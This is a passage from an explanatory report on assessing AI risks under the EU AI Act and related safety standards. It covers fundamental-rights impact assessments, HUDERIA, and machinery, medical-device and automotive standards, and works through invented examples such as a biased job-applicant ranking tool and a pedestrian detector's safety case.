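Rights also differ in who must respect them. Some bind only states, while others are "privately enforceable", meaning that companies also have enhanced legal duties to protect them, for example under data protection or anti-discrimination law. A public agency and a private firm can therefore have different duties when they use the same tool. Court rulings can change all these categories, so a provider may have to revise its assessment even if its product stays the same.

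These definitions do not fit well with the draft's definition of severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences. An assessor who considered only consequences would give a low severity rating to a secret search of someone's messages if it had no further effect. However, the draft does say that severity need not be a number. Its Annex C, whose headings DIN has published, covers the scope, strength and character of each right and the extent of an interference. The annex gives guidance but sets no requirements.

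Including harm to fundamental rights has a greater effect on acceptability. Because the law permits some interference with qualified rights, an action can be a harm under the draft and still be lawful. A nursery that checks its staff's criminal records interferes with their privacy, but it may have good legal grounds. The provider has to record the interference as a harm and then show that it meets the law's conditions. The law permits no interference with an absolute right, so a provider cannot decide that a few cases a year are tolerable.

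### Ranking job applicants

In this invented example, a regional public employment agency receives 10,000 applications a year for short-term office jobs and can interview 2,000 people. A machine-learning tool ranks the applications, and recruiters invite the top 2,000. The tool's provider trained it on the agency's past decisions, in which recruiters favoured people with unbroken careers.

**Affected people.** The tool ranks all applicants, but it particularly disadvantages the roughly 1,000 who have had a career break of more than a year. Most of them are women who were raising children or people who were ill. Under the draft standard, people may also count as vulnerable if they depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, as many unemployed applicants do.

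**Rights at stake.** The provider and the agency identify three.

| Right | Interference | People affected each year | Seriousness | Can the agency reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The tool lowers an applicant's rank because of a career break | 1,000, of whom 80 lose an interview | High | Yes before it fills the job, hardly afterwards |
| Privacy and data protection | The tool labels some breaks "probable illness" on the recruiter's screen | 300 | Medium | Only partly, because recruiters may remember the label |
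| Effective remedy | Rejected applicants get no reasons and cannot contest their rank | 8,000 | Medium | Yes, if it explains and rereads in time |

The figure of 80 lost interviews comes from a test in which recruiters reread a year's applications with all dates hidden. They chose 2,000 people to interview, 200 of whom had taken a career break. The tool had picked 120 of those 200. If one interview in four leads to a job, the other 80 people missed out on 20 jobs between them.

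Overall accuracy would hide this. If the tool makes no other mistakes, it agrees with the recruiters on 1,920 of its 2,000 choices, or 96%.

The number of people harmed depends on what counts as harm. It is 20 if the assessor counts lost jobs and 80 if they count lost interviews. Under the draft's definition it is arguably 1,000, because the tool marked down every applicant with a break, including those who would not have got an interview anyway. EU law allows a neutral criterion that puts women at a disadvantage only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and an unbroken career is hardly necessary for three months of office work.

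The provider starts with the design, as Article 9 requires. It retrains the tool on the recruiters' choices from the test, with the dates removed, and deletes the illness label. The new version picks 180 of the 200. It still misses some people because other details reveal the break, such as experience with software that offices stopped using years ago.

As a safeguard, the agency then has recruiters read the 1,000 applications ranked just below the cut-off before it rejects anyone. They find 10 of the 20 people the tool missed. The agency also gives rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision and ten days to ask for a second reading. It leaves these second readings out of its calculation because few people will suspect that a career break lowered their rank.

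Ten applicants a year still miss out on an interview, and two or three of them miss out on a job. The tool also still processes the personal data of all 10,000 applicants.

Comparing the recruitment tool with the practice it replaced would be a poor guide to harm, although the same comparison gave a reasonable upper limit for the triage tool. The recruitment tool learned its preference from the agency's recruiters, who might have invited only 110 of the 200 people. The first version, which invited 120, would then have counted as an improvement, even though the 80 people it passed over would still have had a good case that they had been discriminated against.

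### The deployer's assessment under Article 27

A provider may not know how each customer will use its tool, so Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain other deployers, mainly lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

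The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Decisions in such areas can greatly affect the people concerned. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), singles out decisions on public benefits and asylum.

The employment agency would have to do the assessment, but an engineering firm that used the same tool to hire its own staff would not, even though its applicants could lose just as much. Anti-discrimination and data protection law would still apply to the firm, and the tool's provider would still have to manage the risks under Article 9.

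The assessment has six parts, which the agency might complete like this:

- The process in which it will use the system: choosing whom to interview for short-term office jobs.
- The period and frequency of use: every working day for two years.
- The people likely to be affected: all applicants, and especially those with career breaks.
- The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of what the provider has disclosed: the three interferences in the table.
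- Human oversight: recruiters read the applications just below the cut-off.
- What it will do if harm occurs, including internal responsibilities and complaints: a named manager can suspend the tool, and applicants can ask for a second reading.

The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment if the facts change. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Like ALTAI, Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to state what level of harm it would find unacceptable. An agency could therefore complete its assessment by accurately describing the original tool, including the 80 lost interviews, and then start using it, even though this might break anti-discrimination law.

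Like the other rules for listed uses, the duty now begins on 2 December 2027. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 still requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to develop a questionnaire template for deployers. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a way to involve affected people in the assessment, had noted that no official template existed. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the template and consider publishing more detailed guidelines alongside it.

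Others have published proposals and guidance without waiting for the AI Office. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes the main elements of a model template. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire, mainly for public authorities.

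The July amendment also lets deployers refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that they may already have had to do, which saves duplicate work. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this option could become a shortcut that reduces the fundamental rights assessment to data protection. In principle, a data protection assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, but the agency's might thoroughly cover who can open an applicant's file and how long the agency keeps it, yet omit career breaks.

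The Spanish consumer organisation CECU raises broader objections in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). It criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for affected people to take an active part. Their participation could matter in the example, because an applicant who has returned to work after five years of caring for a parent would probably think of career breaks sooner than the agency's software team would.

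### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has developed a more detailed method called HUDERIA. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and public bodies and companies can use it but don't have to. Britain's Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the method, which ministers' representatives approved in February 2025, and supporting questions and examples, which they approved a year later.

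The method has four elements. Assessors first study the system's context and identify possible effects. They then consult the people affected where appropriate, assess the effects in more depth, and plan how to prevent or remedy them. Assessors can reorder or omit elements, and they can stop after the first if it shows that the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

Assessors rate each possible harm on four factors:

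- Scale, also called gravity: how serious the harm is, including for those it would hurt most.
- Scope: how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and for how long it affects them.
- Reversibility: how far, and with how much effort, people can return to their earlier situation.
- Probability: how likely the harm is.

The first three together make up severity, so HUDERIA, unlike the EU's grid, counts the number of people affected as part of severity. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) classes a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees as small in scope, a regional agency's filtering of about 10,000 job applicants a year as moderate, and a digital identity system for more than 50 million people as very large.

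Assessors also consider what proportion of each group a system harms. With the first version of the ranking tool, 0.8% of all applicants missed an interview they should have had, compared with 8% of those with career breaks.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the factors. Users may calculate a score, draw up a matrix or write rules, so two careful teams could rank the same harms differently. Suppose an agency scores gravity and scope from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. Revealing one domestic abuse survivor's hidden address to the abuser scores 4 × 1 = 4, and sending a slightly intrusive questionnaire to a million people scores 1 × 4 = 4. A rule that puts every harm of gravity 4 at the top would rank the address disclosure above the questionnaire. The Council of Europe suggests that users take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, but leaves the details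 to them.

HUDERIA also includes "zero questions", which help users decide whether to build or use the system at all and have no equivalent in Article 27. The questions include whether existing technology or working methods could solve the problem better, whether the available data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to reduce the risks.

### Can anyone put a number on a right?

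*The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026) describes the Act as placing fundamental rights at the centre of a risk-based framework. Critics doubt that the two belong together, because a right protects a person even when other people would gain from ignoring it. Treating the other 9,990 people fairly, or saving the agency money, does not help the ten who still lose an interview. An assessor who multiplies the severity of their loss by its probability and accepts the result as low enough has permitted what the right was supposed to prevent.

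The objection is also that the draft standard lets a company set the criteria for its own product, when courts and legislatures normally determine whether an interference is justified. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that nobody had previously used product standards and CE marks to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

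Standards experts have also raised this difficulty on the forum of StandICT.eu, a project that supports European work on standards. One asked for methods to define acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights, since such methods existed for health and safety. Someone replied that the problem is complex because it involves subjective values and social norms, and recommended a document about AI in the management of computer networks.

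Lawyers can reply that human rights law already involves weighing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on a right if they are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. To judge proportionality, a court considers whether the measure serves its aim, whether a less intrusive measure would serve it equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the interference.

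This can lead to a different answer from a fixed limit. If the provider had decided in advance to accept up to 20 lost interviews a year, the improved tool, with 10, would pass. A proportionality analysis would also include the alternatives. If recruiters need six minutes per application, the 3,000 they read with the tool's help (the top 2,000 and the 1,000 below the cut-off) take 300 hours a year. The agency could instead reject only applicants without the required qualifications and have recruiters read the remaining 4,000 applications with the dates hidden, which would take 400 hours. Assume that this method disadvantages nobody with a career break.

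If the alternative took no longer than the tool, the tool would fail the test even if it harmed only one person. The alternative takes 100 hours longer, so the agency has to argue that saving those hours justifies ten people losing interviews. A public agency would struggle to defend using the tool to save ten hours of reading for each person who loses an interview.

Some legal theorists have used numbers for this last step. Robert Alexy proposed rating the interference and the importance of the competing aim as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), then dividing the first by the second. If losing a fair chance of an interview is serious and saving 100 hours is light, the result is 4/1 = 4, and the right prevails because the result is above 1. If someone rates both as moderate, the result is 1 and neither side prevails. The arithmetic shows where two people disagree, but the ratings are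 still legal and moral judgements.

Absolute rights are harder to assess because courts do not weigh them against benefits, although they do consider how likely a violation is. The European Court of Human Rights forbids a state to deport someone to a country where they face a real risk of torture, regardless of the danger the person may pose to the public. A provider could likewise treat any real risk to an absolute right as unacceptable, whatever the system's benefits. It would still have to estimate that risk, and it could not prove that the probability is zero.

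Practitioners tend to defend ratings on the more modest ground that they help set priorities. An organisation that finds twelve possible interferences can use HUDERIA's factors to decide which to deal with first. Mantelero and Esposito (2021), in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, argue that regulators already reason about data use in terms of human rights. They examined more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries, used them to build an assessment model for AI, and tried the model on case studies.

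That is useful evidence that the model can be applied, but the people who applied it had also designed it. Few published trials appear to test these methods with independent assessors, and none of the proposals described here establishes that two teams would reach the same rating. Tokas and colleagues compared four separate ALTAI assessments of one product and found large differences. Repeating the experiment with a ranking tool would be inexpensive, and the differences could well be larger with HUDERIA because it leaves the scoring rule open.

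The critics' objection therefore holds only against a numerical limit that lets the provider stop looking for alternatives once it has met the limit. Counting lost interviews, comparing groups and ranking harms by urgency all helped the people in the example, because without the count nobody would have noticed the 80 applicants behind a 96% success rate. A provider could avoid misusing a limit in this way by adding a condition to its acceptability criteria that it will accept a remaining interference with a qualified right only after comparing the system with less intrusive ways of doing the same job.

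## Safety standards for machines, medical devices and cars

Makers of machines, medical devices and cars had their own standards for risk assessment long before the AI Act. In all three industries, engineers specified how a product should behave and then looked for ways it could go wrong. Machine learning undermined this approach differently in each industry, and each has responded with different additions to its standards.

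### Machines that keep learning

The basic international standard for machinery risk assessment, ISO 12100, dates from 2010. The designer first sets the machine's limits, such as who will use it, in what space and for how many years. The designer then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them. This works if the designer knows how the machine will behave within its limits. But a warehouse robot that keeps learning from its journeys may, after a year, take routes that nobody tested at the factory.

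Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the older machinery directive on 20 January 2027, keeps the same sequence. Its Annex III also requires the maker to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour that are foreseeable when the machine is sold. The robot's maker therefore has to consider what the robot could learn as well as what it does on delivery.

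Annex III also restricts learning. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. For example, if the robot learned from every press of "resume" that the obstruction was harmless, then after many stops for plastic film it might ignore a kneeling worker in a white overall. The maker would have to block that kind of learning, although the robot could still learn which aisle is quickest. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

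Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. This requirement seems impossible for a learned detector to meet, because every detector sometimes misses someone. Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a maker to achieve an objective, the maker must instead come as close to it as possible. A better solution is often to add a conventional safeguard, such as a bumper that stops the robot on light contact.

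Some of the most useful rules apply whether or not a machine uses machine learning. Annex III requires that an operator at any control position can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. An inspector with no knowledge of neural networks could have found that the supervisor who restarted the robot from an office could not check the danger zone, because the office had no picture of the aisle, and that the "resume" command overrode the detector.

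### When a machine counts as self-evolving

According to the European Parliament, six categories of machinery need an outside assessment. Two of them involve self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning: safety components that use it for safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

It is unclear whether this includes a model that stops learning before sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because training is a form of evolution whose results appear during operation, and the unpredictability that concerns regulators remains even if the model no longer changes. On this reading, the robot's fixed detection model would need an outside assessment.

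The opposing argument rests on the wording of Annex III, which refers to a machine's "intended evolution" after it goes on the market and to its "learning phase". Neither phrase fits a fixed model very well. Intertek also sells testing and certification, so it benefits from a broad reading. Still, a fixed detector can miss a worker in a dark coat just as easily as one that keeps learning, and the maker cannot find that weakness by reading the code. A maker that wants to assess its own robot should settle this question with a market surveillance authority before designing the product.

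### How machinery law and the AI Act now fit together

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. For high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For those under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply mainly through the product law. A July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

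The AI Act's risk management article therefore does not apply directly to the robot's detection model. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two months.

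Until the Official Journal cites machinery standards on AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's own standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the new requirements. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

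The move leaves it unclear how far machinery law can protect fundamental rights. Machinery law defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and under the amendment the Commission must add "health and safety requirements". But the AI Act's requirements also protect privacy and equal treatment, and the Commission has to keep protection consistent with the Act. A robot that films warehouse staff all day could interfere with their privacy without injuring anyone. The Commission will have to decide whether a requirement addressing such filming counts as a health and safety requirement.

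The transfer also covers only systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. If the warehouse used software to evaluate individual workers from the robots' recordings, that software would probably fall under the AI Act's list of employment uses, and the Act would apply to it in full.

### Medical devices that work in one hospital and not in another

ISO 14971, whose third edition appeared in 2019, requires the manufacturer to identify a device's hazards from its intended use and its characteristics. For most devices, those characteristics are the same wherever the device is used, so a thermometer that is accurate in Lisbon is also accurate in Helsinki. The triage tool's accuracy, however, depends on how closely a hospital's patients resemble those in its training data. A hospital with many patients over 80 could get worse results than the company did in its tests, even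 with the same product.

In 2023, the British and American standards bodies BSI and AAMI published 34971, a companion guide that helps manufacturers apply the unchanged ISO 14971 process to machine learning. The guide highlights poor data management, bias, security and privacy, excessive trust in the system, and systems that adapt after release. ISO has taken up the same subject in a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2. The point about trust would have prompted the triage company to check early whether nurses really notice 80% of the tool's mistakes.

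The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the main EU guidance on combining device law with the AI Act. The group, which represents the member states, endorsed this non-binding set of questions and answers together with the EU's AI Board. *MDCG 2025-6* explains that both laws apply because device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. A manufacturer can cover both laws in one set of technical documents and one risk management process.

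A single file does not remove every difference between the two laws. For example, device makers use "validation" to mean showing that a device is safe and clinically useful, whereas under the AI Act, validation data is the data developers use to tune a model. A triage company that offered its tuning results as clinical validation would have tested the tool on data that had already influenced its design.

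Under the guidance, human oversight is one way to control risk, but it can also create risk. In its example, a highly autonomous surgical device should not let staff intervene at critical moments if this would endanger the patient. An emergency stop is useful on a warehouse robot, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through closing an artery could be worse than letting it finish. The manufacturer has to use its harm scenarios to decide when a person should be able to take over.

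For devices in the middle risk classes, notified bodies examine technical documents only for representative samples, which must include at least one device from each generic group in class IIb and from each broader category in class IIa. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that this sampling also applies to high-risk AI. A company with several similar tools could therefore obtain a certificate before anyone outside the company has read the risk file for its worst-performing tool.

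Hospitals that build their own tools can avoid the outside check if they meet certain conditions in medical device law. According to the guidance, such tools are therefore not high-risk. This conclusion seems right for software that analyses X-rays but too broad for emergency triage, which the AI Act separately lists as a high-risk use. A hospital that built its own triage tool would probably still have to meet the high-risk requirements, although it could assess the tool itself.

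The July 2026 amendment has overtaken the guidance's answers on when the high-risk duties start and which older devices are exempt.

### Why a car failed to see a pedestrian

Suppose a woman in a long dark coat steps onto a crossing at dusk, and a car with automatic emergency braking does not brake and hits her. Three automotive standards could apply, depending on why the pedestrian detector missed her.

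| Cause | Main standard | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged memory chip corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Memory that detects errors, and a second processor |
| The camera works as specified, but low sun dazzles it | ISO 21448 (2022) | Add radar, or switch the function off and tell the driver |
| The image is clear, but the training data contain hardly anyone in a long coat | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Collect such images, retrain the model and test it on new ones |

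ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how easily those involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The underlying assumption is that a system that meets its specification is safe. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, however, so a detector can meet its specification and still miss a pedestrian.

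Some invented figures show how much faults alone would leave out. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one in 100 million hours. Say that the car needs to brake for a pedestrian twice in 1,000 hours of driving, and that its detector misses 1% of them with the hardware in perfect order. That makes

2/1,000 × 0.01 = 1 missed pedestrian in 50,000 hours,

which is 2,000 times the hardware target.

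The car industry responded with ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that arises without any fault, because a function was inadequate for the situation or because someone foreseeably misused it. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to fix the known hazardous scenarios and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They would readily anticipate low sun, for example, but might not think of a pedestrian in a long coat at dusk until a test car encounters one.

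ISO/PAS 8800 adds methods for the AI component itself, including how to derive its safety requirements, manage its datasets and monitor it in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on the other two standards, and a failure can involve more than one of the three. For example, the missing coats are also an inadequacy of the kind ISO 21448 covers, and a chip that corrupts the model's stored numbers is an ordinary hardware fault inside an AI component. An investigator who finds no fault in the chip would therefore still need to check the causes in the other rows of the table.

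### Functional safety in other industries

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a broader standard on functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommended against using AI to correct faults at any of its four safety levels except the lowest. Engineers in many industries therefore had little guidance on how to use AI in a safety function.

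ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, first distinguishes uses of AI by their role in safety. A robot's detection model is part of a safety function if it triggers the brakes. A boiler's AI combustion controller might not be, if a separate carbon monoxide sensor shuts the burner down, but the controller still affects safety because the sensor must catch every dangerous mixture it produces. In other products, the AI is separated well enough from the safety function that it cannot affect it. The report also covers AI that engineers use to develop a safety system, such as a language model that drafts a hazard analysis.

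It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them. No adequate methods are known for the third. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong to the first class, and the detection model at best to the second. The boiler maker can use the classification to decide whether to add a conventional sensor before paying for tests.

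The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series succeeds a technical report, which could only provide information. As a technical specification, the series can set requirements, and it separates these from guidance and examples.

### Building a safety case with AMLAS

Following these standards produces many documents, but someone still has to explain how they show that the product is safe. A safety case does this through a structured argument in which narrower claims, each backed by evidence, support a main claim such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians on crossings".

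In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages, which the maker of the pedestrian detector might complete as follows. The figures are invented.

**Scoping.** The team works out what the detector must contribute to the safety of the whole car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres a second. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs

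13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 21 metres

to stop. The car must therefore recognise a pedestrian before it is 21 metres away.

The team turns this into safety requirements that it can test on the model. The camera takes ten images a second, and the car moves 1.4 metres between images, so the camera takes ten images while the car is between 35 and 21 metres from the crossing. The car brakes only after three detections in a row, so that a single false alarm doesn't make it brake. The performance requirement is that the model must produce three detections in a row within those ten images. A robustness requirement is that it must also do this in rain and at dusk, and for wheelchair users and people half hidden by a parked van.

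The team sets requirements for how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. For example, photographs taken from a pavement are less relevant than ones taken at the height of the car's camera. The team then prepares separate datasets for developing the model, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.

In the learning stage, the developers choose and train a model, record the reasons for their choices, and test the model. If it fails to detect people in long coats, they may have to return to the data stage.

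To verify the model, people who did not develop it test it on data the developers have never seen. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent approaches without a failure would support a claim that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000.

During deployment, the team puts the model into the car and checks that the earlier assumptions still hold. If the production car has a cheaper camera that takes only five images a second, the model gets five chances instead of ten to recognise the woman, and the evidence from verification no longer supports the claim.

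Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, so a critic can see which claim each piece of evidence is meant to support. For example, if the images of long coats all come from one sunny afternoon, the critic can challenge the claim that the data are complete without disputing the braking calculation.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published a full application of AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. The team trained its detector on simulated images, added a second network to reject images unlike the training data, and released the software and the safety case for others to inspect. They deliberately chose very simple operating conditions. The work shows that a team can complete all six AMLAS stages and publish the argument for others to criticise, but simulated roads differ greatly from real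 ones, especially in bad weather.

Festor and colleagues (2022), working with York researchers, examined the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four treatment hazards and looked for them in American intensive care records. The system recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. After the team changed the training to penalise unsafe choices, the system became safer still without performing worse. But the doctors may have known things about their patients that the records omit, and the study could not show whether patients would have done better on the system's advice.

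A well-known weakness of safety cases is that their writers usually want to show that the product is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for many years must be safe. AMLAS makes gaps in a safety case easier to see, but someone has to look for them. A carmaker could pay a separate team to argue that the detector is unsafe and require the safety case's writers to answer those arguments.

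### One AI law or rules for each industry

Machinery moved to Section B, but the EU institutions disagreed over whether medical devices should too. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving device law to Section B. The European Parliament supported the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reports. The Council wanted both sets of requirements to keep applying directly, and the deal of 7 May left devices in Section A, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

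Industry favours the move because manufacturers would have one set of rules. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, says full integration would have given them a single, streamlined route to compliance. The complaint about duplicate paperwork is only partly convincing, because the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine their files. Conflicting definitions are a better argument. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines separately from the changes that matter under device law. If the triage company retrained its model, it might need a new assessment under one law but not the other.

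Opponents fear that an industry's own law will not replace the obligations it removes. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned before the deal that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The group did not think that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would close the gap. Under a general law, regulators can also apply lessons from one industry to the others. A model that performs badly on people missing from its training data is dangerous in a hospital, a car or a warehouse, and a regulator that oversees only one of these may learn of the problem late.

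The Commission has a new power to limit requirements where a product law already has matching ones, a compromise for products that stay in Section A. The power covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, and most duties of providers and others in the supply chain, but not the deployer's assessment of fundamental rights. Once the Commission has adopted the details, Parliament and the Council have three months to object. If the Commission waits until its August 2027 deadline, device makers will have about nine months between the end of the objection period and the start of their duties.

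For the triage tool, the Commission could reasonably treat device law and the AI Act as equivalent on the order of risk controls, since both put safe design before warnings. Treating their rules on biased data as equivalent would reduce protection. Device law requires representative clinical data, but the AI Act also requires the company to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, even where nobody's health suffers.

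Whether medical devices will move to Section B is still undecided, because the Commission's proposal is part of a wider revision of device law. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. Under the proposal, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts further rules on devices. For machinery, it must adopt rules that reflect those requirements by a set deadline. Legislators who want to move devices could copy that duty and keep the AI Act's requirements in force until the replacements apply.

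## Recording, sharing and updating the assessment

An inspector who questions the triage tool in three years will want to know how the company arrived at 4.8 serious cases per million patients, and whether that figure still holds. The company keeps its reasoning in the risk management file. The technical documentation, a separate set of papers, describes the whole system for market surveillance authorities and notified bodies.

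### What the two files contain

ISO 14971, the medical-device standard behind the draft European one, requires a risk management file that lets a reader trace each hazard through its analysis and evaluation to the control measures, the evidence that they work and the judgement on residual risk. For sepsis without fever, the file would link the first estimate of 20 cases per million and the limit of 5 to the retraining, the timer, the hidden rating, the test on 4,000 emergencies and the second simulation with nurses. If the company stored these documents in one folder without linking them, an inspector might miss that the estimate of 4.8 depends on nurses correcting 80% of the model's mistakes.

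The technical documentation must be ready before the system goes on sale and stay up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. For the triage tool, the main parts might look like this:

| Part | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| General description | The intended purpose, the version number and the hospital software the tool connects to |
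| Development | Where the patient records came from, which outside components the tool uses, and signed and dated test reports |
| Limitations | Worse results on sepsis without fever, and longer waits for less urgent patients |
| Risk management | How the company carried out the process that Article 9 requires |
| Changes | What the company has altered since the first version |
| Standards and declaration | The standards it followed and its signed statement of conformity |
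| Monitoring | The plan for checking the tool after sale |

The provider must keep these documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has not yet created the form, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment sets no deadline for it. In the meantime, the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers detailed help and ends with a self-assessment questionnaire.

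### The SPDX safety field

A company that buys dozens of software components can't read a long technical file for each, but it can ask its suppliers for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. SPDX (2024) is an open specification for such lists. Version 3.0.1 has nine parts, called profiles, and only the core profile is compulsory. The optional AI profile describes models and the software they depend on. The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 5962 also includes the AI profile.

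One field in the AI profile records the result of a general safety risk assessment as "low", "medium", "high" or "serious", the levels that EU authorities use. A shortened entry for the invented boiler controller might read:

```json
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "name": "Boiler combustion controller",
  "software_packageVersion": "2.3",
  "ai_informationAboutApplication": "Sets the gas-air ratio in household boilers",
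  "ai_limitation": "Not tested on gas outside the blends listed in the manual",
  "ai_safetyRiskAssessment": "high"
}
```

A complete entry would also need an identifier and details of who created it and when. The "high" rating comes from the earlier calculation, in which the controller sets a dangerous mixture in one boiler out of 500 and the probability of poisoning is 1/40,000.

The value "high" is easy to confuse with the AI Act's "high-risk" class. According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page, which defines the field, its levels differ from the categories in the Act's provisional agreement. They also differ from those in the Act as adopted. If the maker cut the controller's error rate to 1 in 12,500 boilers, the field would change to "low", but the controller would still be a high-risk AI system because of what its failure could do. A wireless thermostat that could leave a frail person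 in a freezing house might rate "serious" without being high-risk under the Act. A purchasing department that looked for high-risk systems by filtering its suppliers' lists for "high" would miss both products.

The levels come from a method meant for authorities, so a developer who fills in the field is at best predicting how an authority would rate the product.

### How much a record can convey

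A one-word risk level leaves out most of the assessment. A 1/5,000 probability of losing an eye and a 1/40,000 probability of death both count as "high", though a buyer might respond to them differently. The level also depends on how the software is used. A company that sells the same person-detection model for lawnmowers and for warehouse robots has no single correct level to enter, and may not know what its customers are building. Two honest suppliers could easily enter different levels for similar software, just as Tokas and colleagues' assessors disagreed about a single product.

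Longer records also have gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. Developers completed the section on training most consistently and were least likely to complete those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A risk assessor most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation. A standard format does not prevent such gaps. A file can conform to the AI profile in SPDX without supporting the separate profile for datasets, so a valid entry may contain nothing about the training data.

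Bills of materials are much better at tracing components. If version 2.3 of the controller turns out to be dangerous, a maker with good lists can find within minutes every boiler model that contains it. SPDX also allows notes and links between documents, so a supplier could attach the harm scenario and its probability to a risk rating of "high".

### Products that use someone else's model

Many providers now build on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained. If the maker of the symptom checker from the section on ALTAI replaced its own model with one of these, the AI Act would divide the duty to supply information between the maker and the company that trained the new model.

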